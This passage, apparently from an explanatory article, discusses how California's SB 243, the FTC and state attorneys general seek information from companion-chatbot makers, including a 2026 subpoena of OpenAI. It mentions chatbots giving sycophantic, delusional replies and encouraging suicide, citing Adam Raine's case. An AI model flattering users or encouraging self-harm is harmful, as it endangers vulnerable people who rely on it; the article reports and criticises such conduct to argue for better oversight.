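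California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires companies to publish their procedures for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The number of referrals is easy to collect but is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is safe. ChatGPT would have scored well on it in Adam Raine's case, since OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times. The law doesn't require companies to report how often a chatbot encouraged suicide, or which model did so.

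Regulators have asked companies for more information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. These questions overlap with Georgetown's, but the Commission doesn't have to publish the answers. That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. In the letter, which companies were free to ignore, they asked for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval, and for companies to notify users who had received harmful replies.

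Tom's Hardware reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. Companies can't easily ignore a subpoena, and the attorneys general could ask for the model versions, reward signals and test results that families have been unable to get. But investigators often keep such material confidential unless they use it in court.
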